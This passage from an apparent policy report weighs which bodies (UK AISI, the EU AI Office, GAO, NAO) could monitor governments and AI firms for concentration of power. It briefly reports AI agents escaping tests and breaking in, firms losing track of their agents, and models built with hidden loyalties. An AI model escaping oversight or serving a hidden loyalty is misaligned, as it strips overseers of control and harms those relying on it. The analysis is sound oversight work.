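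The measurement model can make a large correction. When experts rated freedom from political killings in the Netherlands, the intervals around their simple averages were so wide that the intervals for the Nazi occupation and peacetime overlapped. The model clearly separated the two periods.

Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that few experts can rate several countries, which makes comparisons between countries weaker than comparisons over time. They also had to assume how much cut-off points typically vary, and call their choice somewhat arbitrary. They dropped an earlier version that tied each year's score to the year before, because Germany's high postwar scores raised its scores for the years of the Holocaust. Recognizing that error required knowledge of the history, and an institute staffed only by model testers might miss a similar error in a less famous case.

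*Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) reports that, across 171 countries, V-Dem's experts disagreed more about the less democratic ones. If the same happens within one country as its institutions weaken, its ratings would become least certain when a monitor most needed them.

AI models can produce thousands of ratings overnight, but they may not be a reliable substitute for the experts. Researchers have tried getting ratings by giving a model a country's name, the year and V-Dem's question. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which compares AI tools on political science tasks, cautions that the models may partly be recalling V-Dem's published scores from their training data. They couldn't do that for a new question about AI and the police, because it would have no published scores. An AI institute that used the models would also be relying on products of the companies it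 was monitoring.

### What more test runs cannot settle

Suppose a police force replaces the officers who approve surveillance requests with an AI agent. An institute sends the agent 100 requests that break the rules, and the agent approves 30. The chief constable says that 100 requests are too few, so the institute sends 10,000. The agent approves 30% again, this time with a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

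Two experts accept the figure but disagree about what it means. One argues that the check on the police is as strong as before, because a judge can still review every approval and human officers probably let through more than 30% of bad requests. The other argues that the check is much weaker, because human officers could refuse together, resign or talk to a journalist if a minister ordered them to spy on the opposition, while the office that controls the agent can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon. They disagree about whether a check consists of correct decisions or of people who are free to refuse, and another million test runs would not settle that.

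V-Dem's model cannot settle this either. It can correct for differences in strictness between experts who have the same concept in mind. If they have different concepts in mind, the model still places their ratings on a single scale, and the estimate mixes the two concepts. Adding experts would make that estimate more precise but would not separate the concepts.

A monitor should write down its definitions before anyone starts rating. V-Dem, for example, defines political killings as killings by the state or its agents, without due process of law, to eliminate political opponents, and then describes each level of its scale. A monitor would have to do the same for a weakened check on power. It would also have to publish the definition, so that people who disagree with it can see exactly what they are rejecting, and show how the result changes under a rival definition.

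Model testers also have to make such choices. UK AISI, for example, scores AI-written laboratory instructions out of ten and chose to treat anything below five as unworkable. But its researchers were able to test some of the instructions by having scientists follow them in a real laboratory. The closest equivalent test for a check on political power is a crisis in which a government tries to ignore that check, and the result would come too late to be useful.

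### Hiring political scientists, or supplying evidence

The institutes could hire the people they lack. UK AISI already has some of the skills, since its persuasion studies are good social science, with control groups and designs registered in advance. It ran the 2025 experiments with colleagues from the Oxford Internet Institute, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT, according to its paper *How do AI models persuade?*. The V-Dem Institute has only 11 staff of its own. A monitor of one country would need perhaps half a dozen political scientists and lawyers and a panel of outside raters. UK AISI could easily afford that, but the US centre has much less money and would find it harder.

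Hiring would provide the skill but would not settle who chooses the raters. V-Dem's money comes mostly from research councils and foundations, so no government it rates picks the experts. If managers who answer to ministers picked the panel, they could choose five lenient experts who would score the government favorably without lying. Having the experts also rate imaginary test cases would correct for some of this leniency, but not if the whole panel shared the government's idea of what counts as a check on power. Ministers might also forbid the work, using the argument Kyle made about bias.

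The institute could avoid most of these difficulties by supplying technical evidence to a monitor based elsewhere. Its testers would answer factual questions, such as whether the police's AI agent obeys an order that its rules forbid, or whether anyone can change the agent's instructions without leaving a record. To keep the testers out of the political argument, the monitor would decide what the answers mean for control of the police, and would publish the answers with its interpretation.

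This arrangement could fail if ministers stopped the institute from running a test or handing over the result, or if the monitor misread a result, for example by taking a clean audit as proof that a system has no hidden loyalty. The monitor would therefore need a few technical staff of its own to commission tests and question the results, and a second supplier in case the institute refused. Sheshadri and colleagues have publicly released their 56 models and their investigator, so a university team could train on them and measure its own detection rate before auditing a real system.

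UK AISI passes half of the competence test. It is strong on AI models and how they change people's minds, but it has no known group of staff who study how parliaments, courts and police forces escape or lose control. The US centre has the same gap and has done less work on how models change people's minds, although NIST's experience with blind testing is an asset. This is the cheapest of the institutes' failures to fix. Ministers could close most of the British gap with one round of hiring.

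## Could the EU AI Office monitor governments' use of AI?

The EU AI Office has very little authority over how the EU's 27 governments use AI. National authorities supervise almost all of that use, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The Office could monitor AI companies better than UK AISI or the US centre, because it can require cooperation that they can only request.

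### What the Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU's 2024 AI Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Office therefore has no legal powers of its own, and the Commission is responsible for what the Office does.

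Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four main powers:

- requesting information and documents from the developer;
- obtaining access to a model in order to evaluate it;
- requiring the developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk;
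- fining the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also take a model off the European market. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, strengthened the Office's powers over AI systems, the products that people use. The Office alone now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, and any system inside the largest online platforms. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. If a company resists, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average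 daily turnover. The Office must also publish its decisions against these companies and name the companies.

These powers would be very useful for monitoring power concentration, but the Commission can use them only to enforce the Act. It could probably ask a developer which people have access to an unreleased version of a model the company sells in Europe, because the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to keep them secure. It would have more trouble justifying a question about how the company divides its computing power among projects. Under the Omnibus, officials also can't reuse the information they collect about AI systems for any other purpose, such as a general study of who is gaining power.

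### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Commission has so far asked questions, and by early December it had not announced a fine or restricted a model.

- **Late August.** The Office sent its first requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. One set covered safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.
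- **October.** The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins by AI agents that had escaped from tests.
- **6 November.** It sent both companies more detailed questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe.
- **Early December.** Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

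This is a reasonable pace for a new regulator. A Commission official had promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, called the earlier approach very cooperative and saw the August requests as the end of a grace period.

Although the Office could demand information, it did not always know what was happening. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If a company can lose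 track of hundreds of agents, a regulator that relies on its answers could easily miss a few executives using an internal model for their own ends.

The Office could also get information from insiders. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which engineers and contractors can report violations anonymously and answer follow-up questions. An employee who saw a developer build a hidden loyalty into a model could use it. Citizens have a separate complaint tool, but it requires their names and doesn't cover the duties of model developers.

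### Models that stay inside the company

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it is therefore uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the companies would reply that they never meant their agents to leave the laboratory.

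This uncertainty matters even more for power concentration than for escaped agents. If an American executive reserved a model for a few allies, the company would not have placed it on the European market, and the Office would have a weak legal basis for demanding access to it. The Act's preamble also exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product it sells or affect people's rights.

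A company can also sell its strongest model only outside Europe, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos 5.1. The Act's duties for that model would presumably begin only when it reached European customers. A law triggered by sales in Europe is well suited to protecting customers, but a monitor would be most interested in the models a company keeps for itself.

### Does "systemic risk" include concentration of power?

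The Act imposes extra duties on developers whose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The definition mentions effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers to meet these duties.

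Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power is not one of them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same four, plus threats to fundamental rights, as examples of what the extra duties cover.

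Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole, a category that covers concentration of power. However, each company first decides for itself whether its model poses such a risk. A company might report that a government customer could use its model to replace officials who would refuse an order, but it would be much less likely to report that its own chief executive could misuse the model.

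The definition is also aimed at harms that spread as many people use a model, but a group seizing power inside a company might need only one copy of the model. The Commission could partly fix this by adding concentration of power to the risks that every signatory must assess. Developers would then have to describe their controls on insiders, and officials could check whether those controls worked.

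### What "exclusively" excludes

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whoever carries out the activity, so it covers an intelligence service's private contractors as well as the service itself. Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security in general. It is based on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

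The word "exclusively" keeps many systems with both civil and security uses inside the Act. If a company sells the same software to a benefits office and a spy agency, the software must meet the Act's requirements. The preamble adds that even temporary use outside national security, such as in a criminal investigation, brings a system under the Act.

However, the preamble lets an intelligence service use a civilian system for national security without bringing that use under the Act. The word "exclusively" therefore gives authorities a reason to check the product and its civilian users, but no right to check how the intelligence service uses it.

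### Can a government choose the label?

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has ruled that governments cannot escape EU law simply by invoking national security. In *Privacy International* (2020), a campaign group challenged a British requirement that phone and internet companies pass bulk records of people's communications to the intelligence agencies. The British government argued that EU law did not apply. The Court disagreed, because the requirement imposed duties on companies, and EU privacy law governs how those companies handle data. It held that EU law forbids such indiscriminate transfers.

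On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court ruled on French and Belgian laws that made companies keep such records about everyone. It defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, which includes preventing acts, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social order. The Court accepted bulk retention only when a government faces a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable, only for a limited time, and only if a court or independent body can review the decision.

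These judgments help a monitor less than they first seem to. The Court distinguished laws that place duties on companies from activities the state carries out itself, and it largely left those activities to national law. An intelligence service running AI on its own servers would fall under national law. The judgments also interpret a privacy directive whose exclusion is worded differently from the AI Act's. The Act's phrase "regardless of the type of entity" seems intended to stop anyone from using companies' involvement to bring security work under EU law.

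Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception* on Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion goes against the earlier case law and that a future ruling could reconcile the two. The first claim is a little too strong, because the EU's legislators may choose to regulate less than the treaties allow. Vogiatzoglou argues more convincingly that national security is hard to separate from public security, which EU law defines similarly. The Act covers police work because it belongs to public security, but a government could easily describe an anti-terrorism unit as belonging to either category.

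The Court would probably test such a description, because the Act uses a term the Court has already defined. A ministry that called its benefit-fraud software a national security system should lose. But someone would first have to learn that the software existed and bring a case. *Privacy International* took over five years from the first complaint to the Court's judgment. The Commission can also take a member state to the Court, but another treaty article lets a government withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

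### What the Act still covers

The Act does restrain governments outside that exclusion. Since February 2025 it has prohibited several practices that a leader trying to escape checks might find useful:

- scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
- building facial-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
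- scanning faces live in public places for police purposes, with exceptions such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) describes the newest prohibition, which took effect on 2 December 2026. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine its public bodies.

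The Act already requires reporting on police use of live facial recognition. Police must notify national authorities of each use, those authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes totals without sensitive operational details. A monitor could extend this arrangement to other systems, since the totals show how often police use a technology without exposing any investigation.

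Most policing and migration systems fall into the "high-risk" category, which includes software for judging the reliability of evidence or assessing the risk a traveller poses. Developers must document and test these systems, and public authorities must assess their effect on fundamental rights before using them. But the Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's legislators blamed late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up authorities. Systems that public authorities are already using when the duties take effect have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their designs change significantly.

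High-risk systems must also appear in an EU register, but police, migration and border entries go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries omit the summary of the fundamental-rights assessment. Secrecy is reasonable for details that would help criminals avoid detection, but harder to defend for the name of the police force and the general purpose of its software, which a monitor would need to count systems. The Commission could use these entries to publish national totals.

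National authorities enforce these rules. For policing, migration and justice, a member state must choose as supervisor either its data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. These include a rule that members can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the requirements of the post. These authorities are better protected from ministers than UK AISI's director or the head of the US centre. The Omnibus also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documents that the supervising authority holds or can obtain.

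The AI Office has a small role in monitoring governments' use of AI. It supervises companies that build AI systems on their own models, but not the ministries that buy those systems. It also has no authority over systems that police or border agencies develop themselves. When an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the national authority has to assist the Office.

### A facial-recognition system with two users

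Suppose a police force buys facial-recognition software to find suspects in recorded footage, then gives the intelligence service a login. The vendor makes only this product and does not build it on a general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore have no part in supervising it.

| Use | Does the Act apply? | Who could check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Police search recorded footage for a burglar | Yes, as a high-risk use from December 2027, or by August 2030 if the system is already in service | The national authority |
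| Police scan faces live in a city square | Yes, already; unlawful outside the exceptions | A judge or independent authority before the scan, the national authority afterwards |
| Intelligence officers use the police system to trace a suspected spy | Not to their searches; the vendor and police keep their duties | The country's intelligence oversight body |
| The service installs its own copy for intelligence work | No | The country's intelligence oversight body |
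| The service searches its copy to help police find the burglar | Yes, because this is police work | The national authority, if somebody tells it |

The third case is the most difficult. Once the high-risk rules apply, such a system must record when someone uses it and which database it searches, so the police log might show hundreds of searches by intelligence officers. The national authority could argue that it has the right to inspect the log because the police system is not exclusively for national security, while the interior ministry could argue that those searches fall under the exclusion. Neither reading is obviously wrong, and until a court decided, the authority would probably see only what the police chose to show it.

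The register would not help, because it would list one police system and not the second user. The second user matters to a monitor because that service can now search pictures that the police collected for other reasons. If the vendor charges for each login, the first sign might be a change to the contract.

### Applying the five tests

For companies, the Office comes close to passing.

- **Mandate.** It covers dangerous models in general, but nobody has told the Office to look for concentration of power.
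- **Access.** The Office can demand information and fine a company that refuses, though its authority is uncertain for a model that stays inside the company.
- **Independence.** No AI company can dismiss its officials or cut its budget. The main pressure comes from Washington, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and formal proceedings could worsen that dispute.
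- **Freedom to publish.** The Office must publish certain decisions about AI systems, but companies can ask it to protect business secrets, and most of what it learns from requests for information remains private.
- **Competence.** The Office has technical staff, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a panel of 60 independent experts. In November it briefed the Act's advisory forum on the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, and that is one of the ways a company could build up a hidden lead.

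The Office lacks the mandate and access to monitor member states' use of AI. It does not supervise ministries that buy AI from someone else, and neither it nor the national authorities can monitor how intelligence services use AI. It does much better on independence, because no single government can dismiss the Commission or close the Office. Governments still nominate commissioners and help to set the EU's budget, so this protection is weaker when many of them object at once. A separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, supervises the Commission's own use of AI.

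The Commission has experience that the Office lacks in assessing governments publicly. Since 2020 it has published a yearly Rule of Law Report on each member state, covering the courts, corruption, the media and other checks on government. Its staff judge whether those checks still work, and it criticises governments by name. It could add a chapter on AI without new legislation, drawing on the Office's technical staff, the register and public contracts. That chapter would show if a police force was replacing officers with software, unless the government had classified the programme.

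## Would audit offices and parliamentary research services be better hosts?

Audit offices would be better hosts than either AI institute for monitoring a government's own use of AI. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress, and Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) audits ministries for the House of Commons. Both have a legal right to government records and have already published reports on AI in government, and the executive cannot dismiss their heads. But their staff know less about AI models than UK AISI's staff. GAO's independence is also in doubt, because in November 2026 Trump nominated one of his own budget officials to lead it for 15 years.

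### Four bodies that answer to legislatures

Two research services do related work. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, writes analysis for members of Congress. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) writes short scientific briefings for both Houses of the British Parliament.

| | GAO | CRS | NAO | POST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to | Congress | Congress | House of Commons | Both Houses |
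| Who appoints the head | President, with Senate consent, after a congressional commission recommends names; 15 years | Librarian of Congress, after consulting a joint committee | The monarch, on a Commons vote; the Prime Minister and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee must agree on the name; 10 years | Parliamentary staff |
| Who can remove the head | Congress, for stated causes | Librarian of Congress | Both Houses, by vote | Parliamentary staff |
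| Power to demand documents | Right to agency records; can sue | Only as agent of a committee that authorises it | Right to departments' records and many contractors' | None |
| Intelligence matters | Cannot sue for records the President designates as foreign intelligence | Mostly public sources | Audits the agencies' accounts but publishes little | Public sources |
| Technical staff | Scientists, an Innovation Lab and cybersecurity auditors, among about 3,000 staff | Policy analysts and lawyers | Digital and data specialists, among about 1,000 staff | A small team of science advisers and visiting PhD students |

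Congress can remove the comptroller general, who heads GAO, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove cannot carry out the laws. That would severely limit a regulator, but a monitor only has to collect evidence and publish it. Because this work does not involve executive power, GAO should also be unaffected by *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned officials who exercise that power.

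The President can influence CRS more easily. He appoints the Librarian of Congress, who chooses CRS's director, and in May 2025 Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden. CRS staff answer many questions in confidence and do not recommend policies, so an annual public judgement of the government would be an odd task for them. They have contradicted presidents, though. In 2006 two CRS lawyers cast doubt on the Bush administration's legal case for wiretapping without warrants. Members of Congress can also pressure the service. In 2012, after Senate Republicans complained, it withdrew a report that had found no clear link between lower top tax rates and economic growth.

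The head of the NAO, the Comptroller and Auditor General, has the best protection of the four. He chooses which subjects to examine, and MPs, not the Treasury, oversee his budget. Departments check the facts in a draft but cannot veto the report. However, the National Audit Act 1983 bars him from questioning the merits of policy objectives. If ministers decided to replace most benefits officers with AI agents, he could report on the cost, the errors and the controls, but not on whether having fewer officials was a good aim. A monitor could work within this limit, because checking who can change an agent's instructions is part of examining controls.

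POST has no right to demand documents and relies on interviews and published research. It would be a sensible place to work out a monitor's definitions, but it couldn't conduct the investigations.

### What GAO has found about AI in government

An executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to list their unclassified and non-sensitive uses of AI, and Congress made this a legal requirement two years later. GAO then checked the lists against the official instructions. Its *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) found that 20 of 23 civilian agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which only about 200 were in operation. Five of the 20 had given full information, and the other 15 had left gaps or made errors. Two had listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations, many of which were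 still open in mid-2024. In one of these, it asked the Commerce Department, which runs the US centre, to complete its own list.

GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) covers 11 agencies whose reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. These figures overstate how much AI was running, since 84 of the 282 were ideas with a written purpose and another 75 were still in acquisition or development. About 61% of the 282 were for internal support, such as improving written communications and finding information. A monitor would care more about the 15% that concerned government services, and about any use in law enforcement.

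The Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, so GAO's work there is more valuable to outsiders. GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), which a Senate committee requested, reports 378 uses as of February 2026. It also describes the department's January 2026 strategy, which calls for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The department's dispute with Anthropic was over the same principle.

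GAO also examined the staff who were supposed to check these systems. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts, and its coordinating council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to fix the staffing. GAO presented the vacancies mainly as an obstacle to adopting AI quickly, but a monitor could publish the same count as evidence that an internal check had weakened.

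### Gaps in the American inventories

The inventories omit classified uses, and agencies write them with little outside checking. The Small Business Administration did not report its uses consistently (Collins 2026, *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*). Totals can also change for reasons unrelated to power. Totals at the Energy Department and NASA fell in 2024 after new guidance clarified what counted as research. Prices may also affect totals, since GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal use to slow as introductory discounts expire (ExecutiveGov, *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*).

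Agencies can also remove information. Since 2025 they have had to identify "high-impact" uses, those that serve as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, and test them before deployment. The Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 such uses, published its updated inventory in July 2026, about three months late. Customs and Border Protection had moved a mobile identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact category without giving a reason, and had deleted the risk information it had entered (FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*). The agency may well have had a good reason, but because of the deletion nobody outside it can check. A monitor should therefore keep dated copies of every inventory so that it can report such changes.

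A complete inventory can still be uninformative. In February 2026, GAO found the required information in Homeland Security's AI inventory, but the entries contain little about how well the immigration enforcement tools work, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Counting entries also gives a program that summarises emails the same weight as a facial-recognition system used at every border crossing.

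Suppose a benefits agency used to have 200 officers deciding appeals and now has 20 who approve an AI agent's decisions. The inventory entry would give the system's purpose and stage of development, which is enough for a monitor to learn that it exists. The monitor would also need to know how many people made the decisions before and after the agent was introduced, who can change its instructions, and who outside the agency can reverse a decision. Agencies already have this information, and little of it would need to be secret.

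### Britain's auditors and the transparency register

The NAO surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023 and published the results in March 2024. Of the 87 that responded, 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes, and 70% were piloting or planning uses. The survey gave Parliament a rough national picture, but its data were self-reported and covered a single point in time. Repeating it with the same questions would be a cheap way to start monitoring.

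The Commons Public Accounts Committee, which takes evidence from officials on the NAO's reports, reported in March 2025 that 28% of central government's IT systems were outdated in 2024, and that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised that year went unfilled. It also worried that a few large technology companies dominated the supply of AI. The MPs were mainly concerned with value for money and competition, but a ministry that depends on one supplier also gives that supplier some power over it.

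Britain's equivalent of the inventories is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register that became mandatory for ministries in early 2024. It covers tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. Its entries are better suited to monitoring than the American ones in one respect, because departments must describe how humans review each tool's output and how people can appeal.

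Departments had published only 33 records on the register by January 2025, as the Public Accounts Committee complained. The duty to publish comes from government policy, not statute, and departments can withhold records on grounds such as national security. The register also leaves out tools that have no direct effect on the public, which could include one that helps managers decide which officials to dismiss. Such a tool could matter a great deal to a monitor, since officials who fear dismissal are less likely to refuse an order.

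### Eighteen months of asking about DOGE

Agencies can defy GAO's right to records, and several recently did. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting programme, put small teams inside federal agencies. Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to find out which computer systems these teams could use. This was close to an investigation of power concentration, because a small group answering to the White House had gained access to several agencies' data.

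GAO worked on the audit from March 2025 to September 2026. According to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026), GAO found that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four agencies, including the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It could not determine how much access they had, because the agencies gave incomplete answers. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to GAO's requests. Lawyers at NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, doubted that GAO could conduct an audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member.

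GAO insisted that it had ample legal authority and said it had often obtained the same kind of information in earlier cybersecurity audits. The law lets the comptroller general sue for records, but when GAO sued Vice-President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records of an energy policy group, the judge dismissed the case because the comptroller general had suffered no concrete injury of his own. GAO did not appeal. Congress reaffirmed the right to sue in 2017, but GAO is not known to have used it over DOGE.

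The audit therefore failed to answer its main question, but it produced a public list of the agencies that refused and the reasons they gave. Neither AI institute could have compiled that list, because no ministry has a duty to answer the institutes.

### A White House nominee for Congress's auditor

The White House's quarrel with GAO is mostly about spending. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved, and GAO tells Congress when it finds a violation. In September 2026 Trump moved to cancel more than $800 million with five days left in the financial year, so that the money would expire before Congress could act. GAO found this unlawful within days (GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*). The administration argues that GAO, as part of the legislative branch, has no authority over the executive, and Russell Vought, the White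 House budget director, has called the office "hyper partisan".

GAO has found 12 violations by Vought's office, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026). GAO kept publishing such findings despite White House objections, whereas the US centre reportedly stopped publishing its model assessments when officials told it to. This is much better evidence of freedom to publish than any from the AI institutes.

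But GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has led it as acting comptroller general. Under a 1980 law, when the post falls vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties must recommend at least three people to the President. In 1981 the commission agreed on eight names. In the 1990s the two parties sent Bill Clinton separate lists, and he chose David Walker, who was on both (Krawzak 2026, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*).

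The commission did not meet in November 2026. Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the responsible Senate committee, gave Democrats less than a day to send names. The commission's six Republicans submitted three, and Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management. Paul replied that the parties had also sent separate lists under Barack Obama and that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months. RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026) adds that the statute does not explicitly require bipartisan agreement. That reading is fair, but earlier commissions interviewed candidates and deliberated before they split, so the precedent is weaker than Paul suggested.

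Ueland, who has spent much of his career on the Senate staff, told the committee that he would not be "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody". He admitted that he had deliberately not read GAO's impoundment findings, to avoid prejudging them. He distanced himself from Vought, who once said GAO "shouldn't exist".

At an event in April, Ueland hinted that AI could review executive orders, budget office memos and other policy documents to keep them consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent" (FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*). Presidents have long had staff who check that agencies follow their policies, and software might only do this faster. A monitor would want to know whether the same software could flag officials who were slow to comply. As head of GAO, Ueland would decide whether the office investigated this.

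The committee approved Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO by eight votes to seven on 1 December. In an open letter dated the day before, 540 former GAO employees objected to the process and warned that evidence becomes easy to dismiss if one party regards GAO's leadership as partisan (FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, then kept the nomination out of a single vote on a group of nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). On 4 December he refused to let the Senate speed it up. John Curtis, another Republican critic, had by then come to support Ueland.

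The delay matters because Democrats take control of the Senate in January. If Ueland is confirmed before then, he will be responsible for every GAO report on AI in the executive branch until late 2041. Bobby Kogan of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out that Congress could remove him in 2029 if Democrats then hold the presidency and both chambers (Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly*). Until then, the rule that protects an independent comptroller general would also protect one loyal to Trump, because Trump could veto the joint resolution needed for removal and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber.

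### How Congress closed its technology office

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own specialist adviser on technology. The office operated for two decades under a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. It had about 140 permanent staff at the end and cost roughly $22 million a year. It produced some 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to computer security.

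The Office of Technology Assessment survived a serious clash with the executive. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. He judged the prospect of a near-perfect defence too remote to serve as a basis for national policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. The office had outside experts review it and, because they supported it, did not withdraw it.

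Congress ended the office itself eleven years later. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. They argued that the reports took too long and that universities or GAO could do the work. The complaints had some merit, since a major study often took two years. But the savings were tiny, and some of the office's defenders suspected resentment over reports that Republicans disliked, including the one on missile defence. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, tried to save the office but failed. Congress stopped funding it without repealing its founding law, and it closed in September 1995.

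GAO fared better with the same Congress, which cut its budget by about a quarter over two years but kept it open. Members of both parties needed GAO's audits, and dozens of laws required them. The pattern recurred in 2025, when House Republicans proposed cutting its budget from about $812 million to about $415 million, but the final spending law left it level. A small monitor inside a large audit office would therefore probably be safer than a new office with one unpopular task, though the head of the audit office could still deny it staff without a vote in Congress.

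### Majorities, requests and unreleased models

One fair objection to a legislative host is that the leader being monitored often controls the majority in Congress or Parliament. That majority sets budgets and can ignore reports, and in Washington it also confirms the comptroller general. The opposition still has some useful rights. GAO began the DOGE audit in March 2025 at the request of Democrats, although Republicans controlled both chambers. In Britain an opposition MP chairs the Public Accounts Committee, but government MPs usually outnumber opposition MPs on it.

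Members' requests also reflect their own interests. Democrats wanted the DOGE audit partly because DOGE was Trump's project, and a Democratic majority might ask fewer questions about a Democratic president's AI systems. Such motives don't make the evidence wrong, but they affect which subjects get attention and for how long. A monitor has to track the same indicators every year, whoever is in office. Congress could arrange this by requiring an annual report by law, as it already does for many GAO reviews. The comptroller general can also start work on his own initiative, though Congress requests or mandates most of GAO's work. The NAO has less of this problem because its head chooses the subjects.

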